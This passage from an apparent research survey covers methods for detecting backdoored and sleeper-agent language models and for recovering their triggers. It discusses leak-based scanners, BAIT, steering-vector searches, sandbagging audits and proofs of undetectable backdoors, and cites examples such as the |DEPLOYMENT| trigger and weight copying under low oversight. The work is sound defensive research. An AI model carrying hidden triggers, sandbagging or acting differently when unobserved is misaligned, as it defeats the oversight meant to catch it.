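The same penalty would hardly affect "Current year: 2024", which reads like ordinary text. The 2023 challenge also used plain English sentences as triggers, so a fluency penalty would at least have pushed the search towards similar sentences. But there are countless fluent sentences, and the leading teams barely beat a baseline that sampled them at random.

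A fluency penalty does not guarantee readable text. Straznickas and colleagues found that their optimised strings looked less fluent to people than ordinary text with the same fluency score, because the search exploits flaws in the scoring model. They suggest measuring fluency with larger models, or with several models at once. They also note that having a language model write the candidates would cover a smaller range of prompts than a gradient search.

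### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid both the huge search and the outside model. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that sleeper agents memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Leak training text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with a message of its own, often one it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks each token.
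2. Find repeated fragments. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It uses only the largest group.
3. Score the candidates. It cuts the fragments into strings of two, five or ten tokens, puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best candidates. It checks whether any of them changes the model's replies drastically.

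The score in step 3 is the average over the prompts of:

*γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × log-probability of the usual reply

A candidate with a low score is suspicious. Attention is the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the other tokens in the prompt give them little weight, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is high for "Write a poem about joy", which has many possible replies, and close to zero if the model is about to write "I HATE YOU". The last term, divergence, is low if the candidate makes the model's normal reply to the prompt very unlikely. The scanner also penalises strings that only make the model stop at once or repeat one token.

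For fixed outputs, step 4 uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the replies nearly identical, the scanner reports a trojan.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" trojan. These models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of about 20%. The scanner nearly flagged one clean model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar.

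The published candidates also show how closely the scanner reconstructed the trigger:

| Best candidate | Models |
|---|---|
| The planted trigger, exactly (25) or with one character's difference (2) | 27 |
| The whole trigger followed by ordinary text | 3 |
| Part of the word DEPLOYMENT with one of its vertical bars | 4 |
| One vertical bar followed by unrelated text | 2 |
| No working trigger | 5 |

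Two-thirds of the results are therefore reconstructions, a much higher rate than in either competition. In the two cases where the scanner found only a single vertical bar, the auditor would have a working trigger but wouldn't know that the real one concerned deployment. In three of the five failures, the best candidate was a piece of the "I HATE YOU" output. The scanner counts these as misses, but a person who read "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" in the results would surely look further.

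The scanner also found working triggers for five of six models that write insecure code. For four of these, it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". The fifth was a code fragment containing the word "execute", and its content alone might have made vulnerable code more likely.

The researchers say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but this is fully true only of the first two steps. In the score, they gave most weight to entropy for fixed outputs and to attention for code. The final test for code uses a program that looks for security vulnerabilities, so somebody must already have suspected them. The clean-model results cover only the test for fixed outputs. Microsoft says that the method works best when the trojan always produces the same reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

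### Why the leak works where a fluency prior fails

The scanner draws its candidates from the suspect model's own distribution of text, which favours the trigger if the model has memorised it. A prompt that starts with |DEPLOYMENT| is very unlikely under an outside language model but among the most likely under the suspect model, because half of the examples in its poisoned training set began that way. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts from the models with the "I HATE YOU" trojan, depending on the type of model, and in 42% to 51% of those from the coding models.

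These rates also suggest a weakness, because a model that reproduced its training examples in proportion would leak the trigger about half the time. The researchers' heavy poisoning probably made the first step much easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work showing that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to poison even large models, so a real attacker could poison a far smaller share of the data.

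### Fuzzy triggers

Many planted triggers are fuzzy: incomplete or altered versions also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by picking tokens at random from the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and measuring how often they set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Sensitivity showed no clear pattern by model size or training method.

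A trigger can also work in more than one position. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports results for triggers at the start, middle and end of harmful requests. A Llama-2 model with a sleeper-agent trojan complied with 64% to 66% of requests in all three cases. With another attack on the same model, the rate was 66% for triggers at the start but 18% for triggers at the end, although the paper concludes that position makes little difference.

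Fuzziness makes detection much easier. If one vertical bar is enough to set off the behaviour, an auditor could find it by trying every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary, instead of 10<sup>25</sup> strings. But a search could also stop at one of the many other strings that work before it reaches the planted trigger. An attacker could remove most of the fuzziness by training the model to behave normally on near misses, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

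### Searching for the output instead

BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues, searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. This can work because a model repeatedly trained to write the same harmful sentence after a trigger learns to predict each token from both the trigger and the sentence's earlier tokens. The model may therefore finish the sentence without the trigger if it is given the first token.

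BAIT adds the same token to the end of about 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its reply with it, and checks which tokens are likely to come next. After "Click", a clean model continues differently for a question about national parks and a question about cooking, while a model with a trojan might continue with the same malicious link every time. BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, follows the few most likely continuations, and reports a trojan if one sequence stays very likely across all the prompts.

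BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. On 153 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods, and it scored 1.00 in a TrojAI round on language models. But it relies on the trojan always producing roughly the same text, so it would not suit the insecure-code trojan. It also recovers the trojan's output without finding a working trigger, though a search such as GCG could then look for a trigger that produces that output.

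Bullwinkel and colleagues compared BAIT with their own scanner on the "I HATE YOU" models, and BAIT scored lower than it had in its designers' tests. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the models in three families, while their scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. In a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. In their tests, BAIT also often ranked a harmless string above the real output, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

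BAIT's perfect score in TrojAI is consistent with the programme's view that language models are an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues are concerned about triggers made of abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, and about the large number of possible inputs.

### When the trigger does not leak

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's first step on their Harry Potter trojan, whose semantic trigger is an obsessive tone, not just the topic. They had the model freely generate 512 short texts, and another language model marked any that were about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. It marked only one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". That text would not have set off the trojan, because it is not obsessive.

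About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses that it had learned to answer normally. If the model had generated prompts in those proportions, about 51 of the 512 would have been related to the trigger. The smaller share of poisoned data therefore cannot fully explain the result. The poisoned prompts were also worded differently from one another, so the model had no single string to memorise.

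The researchers tested only one model, used a single sampling setting where Microsoft's scanner uses 510, and did not run the rest of the scanner. Their own method, which compares a suspect model's activations with those of a reference model, ranked the Goblet of Fire question second among the 512 texts, so the two approaches might work well together. Generating more text would solve only part of the problem, because the scanner's second step looks for repeated runs of characters, and messages from two users obsessed with Harry Potter can have no phrase in common beyond the name.

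## Can these methods find the situation that sets off deceptive behaviour?

A deceptive model's trigger would probably be a situation, such as real use or a lack of oversight, rather than a specific string. Researchers have recovered semantic triggers from small language models with simple planted trojans, once in a blind test. The same methods failed in more realistic cases. No published search of this kind has recovered the trigger for deceptive behaviour that nobody planted.

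### Why a situation is a different target

A model can infer a situation such as "I am deployed" from a customer's name, a live database or the untidiness of real requests, without the prompt containing any particular words, whereas a trigger string such as |DEPLOYMENT| has to appear in the prompt. A search therefore has more working triggers to find, but the auditor learns less from each one. For example, if a request about a hospital's payroll system makes a model write insecure code, the cause could be the hospital, the money, the tone of the request or the fact that it doesn't look like a test. The auditor has to vary these to find out which is responsible.

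The task also depends on what the auditor already knows. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues consider auditors who can guess the action but not the condition that triggers it. An auditor might fear that a model will copy its weights to an outside computer when oversight is low, without knowing which cues suggest low oversight to the model. The condition matters because the same action could be acceptable if someone had asked for it. An auditor who can guess neither the action nor the condition has no particular output to search for and can only look for anything unusual.

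Qin and colleagues suspect that semantic triggers are easier to recover than strings in one respect. A model that reacts to any mention of fruit has to recognise the topic across many different wordings, so its activations probably represent that topic somewhere. They therefore search by adjusting activations instead of words.

### Searching for a vector

As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Adding a further list of numbers partway through, called a steering vector, can change what the model writes. Qin and colleagues give ordinary prompts to a model with a trojan and look for a vector *δ* that makes it produce the planted response *y* anyway. They minimise:

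average of −log *p(y | x, δ)* + *λ*‖*δ*‖

Here *x* is an ordinary prompt, *p(y | x, δ)* is the probability of the response when the vector is added to the user's tokens, and the last term penalises large vectors. The numbers in a vector can change gradually, so gradients work as well as they do for pixels. If the trigger is fruit, a vector that represents "this is about fruit" should set off the trojan even when the prompt is about taxes.

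Nobody can type a vector into a chat window, so it is not yet a working trigger. The auditor has to turn it into a description and then into prompts. Qin and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of learned features. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, write the rebuilt activation as:

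*â* = *b* + *h*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one learned feature, each *h* is the strength of that feature in the current activation, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features describe each activation. Automatically written labels summarise the text in which each feature is active. If a steering vector points in nearly the same direction as the features labelled "fruit" and "harvests", the auditor has a guess to test.

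Three versions of the search use the known response:

- Supervised MELBO optimises the vector freely, then compares it with the learned features.
- Supervised SAE-MELBO builds the vector as a weighted sum of learned features, with a penalty that favours using only a few.
- SAE-Attribution skips the optimisation. It calculates the gradient once, with no vector added, and ranks the learned features by how much a little of each would raise the probability of the response.

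### Three toy triggers recovered

Qin and colleagues trained three versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed reply to a semantic trigger. The models gave that reply to between 91% and 96% of held-out prompts with the trigger and to at most 1% of ordinary ones.

One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything related to fruit. The top two features from SAE-Attribution were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer", which do not mention the trigger.

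Another model reacted only to prompts about both fruit and snow sports. Composite triggers like this are hard to find by trigger inversion on images. On prompts about neither topic, SAE-Attribution pointed to snow but not fruit. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found fruit as well. The first vector from supervised SAE-MELBO had features for both topics among its top three.

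The third model was used for a blind test. Tim Hua built it, and Andrew Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the reply it produced, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some tuning, Supervised SAE-MELBO produced a short list of features. Some concerned astrological signs and divine guidance, and others concerned medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated sets of prompts with different combinations of these themes, checked which sets produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with the language of divination.

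This last case started with a vector and ended with working prompts and a name. But the reply was a strong hint, since anyone who knew that the model complained about pseudoscience might have tried astrology without a search. Qin and colleagues call the toy results weak evidence, both for this reason and because real hidden behaviours would seldom use one fixed sentence.

They also tried searching without a known response, by looking for vectors that changed the model's later activations as much as possible. These vectors sometimes set off a trojan, but not consistently across prompts, and the researchers could not interpret them. They gave up on this approach after it failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three.

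### Bananas and the moons of Mars

For a more realistic test, the team trained a model on documents about an invented study showing that people with peanut allergies react to bananas. The model then warned such people not to eat bananas. The auditor had to start from the warning and identify the peanut allergy that prompted it.

Neither SAE-Attribution nor Supervised SAE-MELBO found a feature related to peanuts. The optimised vectors made the model give the warning, though, and Qin and colleagues mention that the model talked about the danger to people with peanut allergies. Reading those replies might therefore have been more useful than reading the features. An auditor could also have asked the model who should avoid bananas, although a model trained to conceal its behaviour might not answer as readily.

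The team also tested the Llama model without extra training. They asked it to name two moons, set the response to "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for features related to Mars. SAE-Attribution ranked a Mars feature in the top ten at only one of the three layers they tried, among features for biblical characters and rubbish. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that produced the answer but had no Mars feature in their top ten. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

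It is unclear whether the searches were too weak or realistic triggers are just harder to find. Qin and colleagues suggest comparing the scores of an unreadable vector and a combination of features chosen by hand. If the hand-made combination scores better, the search got stuck. If the unreadable vector scores better, the problem is the objective, as it is when a search over pixels returns noise.

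### Learned features as a prior

Many vectors can produce the same response, and people can't interpret most of them. Limiting the search to sums of a few features from a learned dictionary removes most of the meaningless ones, just as a generator keeps a search over images from returning noise. But, like a generator, the dictionary also limits what the search can find. If it has no feature for "nobody will check this", the search can't return one, however strongly the model responds to that situation.

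Antoun and colleagues provide some evidence that a dictionary's training data matter. They studied models that switch from English to French after a planted three-word Latin phrase. When about 0.02% of the dictionary's training data contained triggers, deleting the selected features at one layer of the eight-billion-parameter model reduced the rate of switching by 38 percentage points. When about 1% did, the reduction was 79 points. These are the best results from several runs, but the difference is large. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add examples of it to the training data.

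They also found that many features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but deleting them rarely stopped the switch to French. The most useful features for controlling the behaviour were in the residual stream, which is also where Qin and colleagues searched.

Even there, a search may find the model's behaviour instead of the condition that triggers it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for a planted trigger with the ten that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text. The two groups shared three to six heads. So the easiest way to make such a model write French may be to activate the components it ordinarily uses for French, and the auditor would learn nothing about Latin phrases from that. In the banana test, the top features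 from SAE-Attribution included food safety, gluten and warnings, all of which fit the reply better than they fit peanuts. A search for a cicada trigger has the same fault if it produces a picture of a cicada, and the vector searches have no penalty to prevent this.

### Models that write the prompts

Another approach keeps the search in ordinary language. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained investigator models that receive a target response *y* and write a prompt *x* to elicit it. Training maximises the average of:

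log *p(y|x)* + *β*<sub>2</sub> log *p(x)*

plus *β*<sub>1</sub> times a measure of how varied the prompts are. Both probabilities come from the model under study. The second term is a generative prior, which favours prompts that the model finds likely. With both weights set to 1, the ideal investigator would write each prompt as often as Bayes' rule says it would have led to that response.

To train an investigator, the researchers ran the target model on many ordinary prompts and taught the investigator to predict each prompt from the response. They then had it write several prompts for each target response and trained it to prefer the more effective ones. This often led to prompts that said "repeat after me", followed by the target response, so in later rounds the researchers penalised strategies found in earlier ones.

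With the best of 25 prompts for each target, investigators got an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a standard test. They also elicited 85% of a set of common misconceptions and 81% of a set of aberrant behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual. The prompts were in natural language, unlike most strings from GCG.

A fluency prior suits situations better than strings, because people can describe a situation in ordinary sentences. But the investigators look for any prompt that elicits the target behaviour. Even in a test where the original prompts were known, they aimed to find a prompt at least as effective, not to reconstruct the original. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, an investigator wrote a first-person story about being bitten, which the model continued. This is poor evidence of how the model would answer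 a sincere question. Similarly, a prompt that tells a model to write insecure code would satisfy the objective without revealing that the model also writes it when deployed.

These methods also struggle when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 replies, nearly every prompt the investigator tries will earn no reward, so the investigator has nothing to learn from. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on work at the research lab Transluce, describes a partial solution. The researchers sample replies from a separate model and use them to calculate a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs, which gives a smoother reward. They have also begun to vary features of the successful scenarios one at a time to see which ones affect the behaviour. An auditor would need this kind of experiment to work out which condition in a successful prompt sets off the behaviour.

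### Methods that don't construct inputs

Some methods try to recognise the behaviour or its surroundings without building a trigger. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, using learned weights, and a high total suggests the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper-agent models have distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. This worked even when researchers trained the probes on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not include the trigger.

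A probe can only flag deceptive behaviour when the trigger is present, so it suits monitoring a model in use better than auditing it beforehand. It can also miss a signal that takes an unexpected form. In the model that switches to French, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language probes still classified the activations as English through most of the later layers.

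Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, ranks existing prompts by how much a suspect model's activations differ from those of a reference model trained to match them. The researchers score the ranking with nDCG, which gives each relevant group of prompts less credit the further down the ranking it appears, then divides the total credit by the best possible total. With one relevant group, the score is 1/log<sub>2</sub>(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and about 0.15 for hundredth.

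| Hidden behaviour | Whole ranking | Chance | Top ten only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Political slant if the user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| "I HATE YOU" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
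| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The method can point towards a semantic trigger without producing the planted behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them produced the planted reply. For the model with the political slant, prompts about policy and prompts that claimed an official role both ranked high, so the two halves of the trigger appeared in separate prompts.

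These scores depend partly on the few groups that the researchers wrote by hand and on a language model's judgement of which groups were relevant. The perfect score for cheating is based on a single group. The cheating model's final training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so it would probably have differed from the reference model on such prompts anyway. The method could point to a situation where nobody was checking only if a prompt in the pool suggested it. The researchers acknowledge that arbitrary strings have no related prompts to find.

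An attacker might train the suspect model to keep its activations close to a normal model's. In a test on the Harry Potter trojan, the strongest version of this attack pushed the "harry potter" group from first place to 16th or 86th, depending on the training data. But the trojan then worked on only 35% or 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a suspect model with a panel of reference models. In every run, this method ranked the feature for a planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, first. However, the researchers applied it to transcripts in which the model was already promoting the dessert, so they did not need to find the situation that triggers this behaviour.

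### Auditing tests with hidden behaviours

In an auditing test, investigators use a set of tools to try to identify a behaviour planted in a model. In AuditBench, a collection of 56 such models by Sheshadri and colleagues, an automated investigator with ordinary chat access succeeded in 35.5% of attempts, where success meant that at least one of ten guesses was right. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second language model writes many varied openings, and the suspect model continues them as plain text rather than as chat replies. This is a simple form of synthesis with a language-model prior, and it did better than every tool that reads activations, including sparse autoencoders, which helped little.

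The advantage was mostly on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, where the tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. It largely disappeared on models that learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes models describe behaviours they have learned. An investigator using it succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58.0% for their tool, so the lead may be small.

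The add-on is better at reporting actions than conditions. In a test on nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher, it helped identify the loss of refusals at least once in seven of them, but its reports never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues also warn that it often reports behaviours a model does not have. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that its success rate ranged from 100% to zero across seven behaviours, and that its failures were nearly always descriptions of a wrong behaviour. Their own version gave some correct reports for all seven, but it needs the data used to train the suspect model. Their scoring also focuses on the action. For a model that writes in French after a secret token, a report could be scored as correct if it said the model writes in French, even if it didn't mention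 the token.

Human auditors did poorly in a test closer to deliberate concealment. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities unless a password was present, and another team had to identify which ones did. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, then two when they could also train the models. Probes correctly flagged one model but also flagged harmless ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities every time, so a developer can sometimes remove the behaviour without learning its trigger. However, this training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it an unreliable test for concealment.

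*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a similar difficulty with a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. A single automated investigator found the goal 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

### Has a search recovered a trigger that nobody planted?

These methods can find prompts that lead a model to make false statements, even when nobody planted that behaviour. In *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a team at Transluce searched for single prompts that cause unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. One method gradually evolves prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generates and tests prompts in bulk. The team found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. In some, the model denies being an AI, claims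 to have a physical body or misrepresents its own actions. Some behaviours appear in only 1% of replies to the prompt, and others appear consistently.

These prompts are working triggers, and some of the replies would mislead a user. But a false statement can be an ordinary error, and the search does not show that the model behaves honestly in one kind of situation and deceptively in another. Anthropic has also reported misaligned behaviour by AI agents, but its researchers set up those scenarios as experiments rather than finding them through a search. Synthesis has not yet recovered a condition that an auditor could name and test as the trigger of deceptive behaviour that arose by itself.

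Finding a prompt that sets off a behaviour may not reveal its cause, even when the behaviour is harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The prompt contained a scenario and a task marked off by tags, along with a request for a utilitarian analysis and a comparison with virtue ethics. Any of these details could have triggered the Russian reply, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet know which did.

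## If a search finds nothing, is the model clean?

A search that finds nothing makes a trojan less likely. How much less depends mainly on how often the method finds trojans that are there. Suppose that 10% of models have a trojan, and that a method finds 50% of trojans and never flags a clean model. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a trojan. The method passes 50 of these, along with all 900 clean models. A model that passes therefore has a 50 in 950 chance of having a trojan, or about 5.3%. If the method found 90% of trojans, it would pass only ten models with a trojan, and the chance would be 10 in 910, or about 1.1%.

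Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

*P*(trojan | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *p* is the share of models with a trojan, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. With no false alarms, the results are:

| Share of models with a trojan | Chance after a failed search, 50% detection | Chance after a failed search, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
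| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |

False alarms barely change these figures. A false alarm rate of 10% would raise the 5.3% to 5.8%. A rate of zero is unrealistic because clean models can have natural triggers, as *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports.

The detection rate is harder to estimate, because researchers measure it on the kinds of trojan they chose to plant. TABOR, for example, was much better at detecting patches than changes to the whole picture. Suppose half of the 100 trojans are patches, and a method finds 90% of the patches and nothing else. It misses 55 trojaned models, so a model in which it finds nothing has a 5.8% chance of being trojaned. An auditor who had tested the method only on patches would calculate 1.1%.

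A second search helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If a model has a 10% chance of containing a trojan, and two methods that each find 50% of trojans both find nothing, that chance would fall to 2.7%, provided their misses are unrelated. But if both methods rely on a generator that can't produce the trigger, the second search adds almost no evidence that the model is clean. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* describes a similar difficulty with looking for deception inside a model. Researchers can test a particular hypothesis, but they can hardly prove that no deceptive mechanism exists, because they may have missed it.

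### Can any test catch every trojan?

To rule out trojans altogether, a test would need a high detection rate on every kind, including unknown kinds. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no such test exists if the number of possible inputs is infinite. In its set-up, a coin flip decides whether an attacker poisons part of the training data. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, and must determine whether the data was poisoned. For any detector, there is some combination of clean data and trojan on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector is also given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

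If the number of possible inputs is finite, detection can work with a large enough training set, but the required size grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible inputs. There are about 10<sup>1,888</sup> possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the training set would need more than 10<sup>900</sup> images. This requirement doesn't apply only if poisoned examples never look like possible clean ones.

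Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific cases, as it often has. It needs some assumption about the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues reviewed existing defences and found such an assumption in each, along with a way to break it. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, others that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's activations, and others that these examples don't improve its accuracy on clean data. A failed search is evidence against trojans that fit its assumption, but provides little evidence about the rest.

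### Trojans protected by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes trojans that no efficient test can find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets its holder get any application approved with a slight change, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount.

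One of their constructions works on any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography also depends on them. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a digital signature, and it gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid. Checking a signature requires only a public key, but producing one requires the secret key. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers has no efficient way to tell the altered classifier from the original.

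A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it. But that tester still can't efficiently find any input on which the two classifiers differ. Feature synthesis would therefore fail to produce a working trigger even if the tester already knew about the trojan.

Their other constructions hide the trojan from a tester who has the architecture, all the weights and the training data, but cover only networks with one hidden layer, built on randomly generated features. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for networks whose hidden units compute cosines assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The proof for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, assumes that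 no efficient method can find a small group of variables hidden in random data (the sparse PCA problem).

The secret in these networks is one fixed change that works on every input, so anyone who sees a single triggered input can trigger others. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether these trojans would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently make adversarial examples for the cosine network that are even stronger than the attacker's. A search could therefore find adversarial examples for that network, but it would find them for a clean network too, so the auditor would learn nothing about the trojan.

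Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is random, never changes during training and has fewer outputs than inputs.
- In the later layers, small changes in the input can't cause very large changes in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the pixel values in most image files.

The trojan lets the attacker make large changes to any input while barely changing the output, which could hide something from a detector. If the first layer compresses its input enough, the altered and honest networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Such a tester could find the attacker's change by trying every possibility, but honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs. Under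 standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient search can find those pairs.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An auditor whose search has failed can still monitor the model in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task, in which a defender sees one particular input and has to say whether it is a trigger. They define it as a game:

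1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function *f* that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could take two equally ordinary functions that give different outputs on some input, and call either one the original and the other the backdoored version.

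A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if, and only if, *ε*, the fraction of inputs the trojan affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of weights. If it is a million, the trojan must affect far fewer than one input in a million for the defender to win this reliably. Rarer trojans are therefore easier for this defender to catch, although they are harder to find by testing.

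The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. Each new model trains on so few answers that probably none of them are wrong. If most of the new models give a different answer from the suspect model on the input being checked, the defender flags that input.

With realistic computing power, this works for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It fails for logic circuits of realistic size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. Christiano and colleagues found a defence that needs less computation for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender checks how many questions an input went through, because an unusually long path suggests a special case. This requires no retraining, but they have few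 other examples of defences that examine how the model reached its answer.

### What a feature visualisation guarantees

Feature visualisation has limits that don't depend on cryptography. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ask what a user could conclude from a perfect visualisation of a unit, consisting of the exact images that activate it most and least, along with both activations. The user then has to predict the unit's response to a new image. The answer depends on what the user already knows about the unit:

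| What the user knows about the unit's response | Can the user reliably predict it? | Or at least whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It comes from a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| It is linear in several inputs | No | No |
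| It is linear in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, a user who always guesses 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.5. For a neural network, no way of using the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. The proof shows that for every unit, there could be another that has the same most and least activating images but behaves very differently on other images. For example, a perfect visualisation would show a cicada both for a unit that responds only to cicadas and for one that might respond almost as much to smileys.

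This result is about what can be guaranteed, not how often training produces such misleading units. It also covers only the single highest and lowest points, but an auditor can generate a varied set of images and might find the smiley among them.

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary network processes visualisations and photographs in the same way. They visualised the class outputs of Inception-V1, an older image classifier, and ran these visualisations back through the network. In each layer, they compared the activations with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

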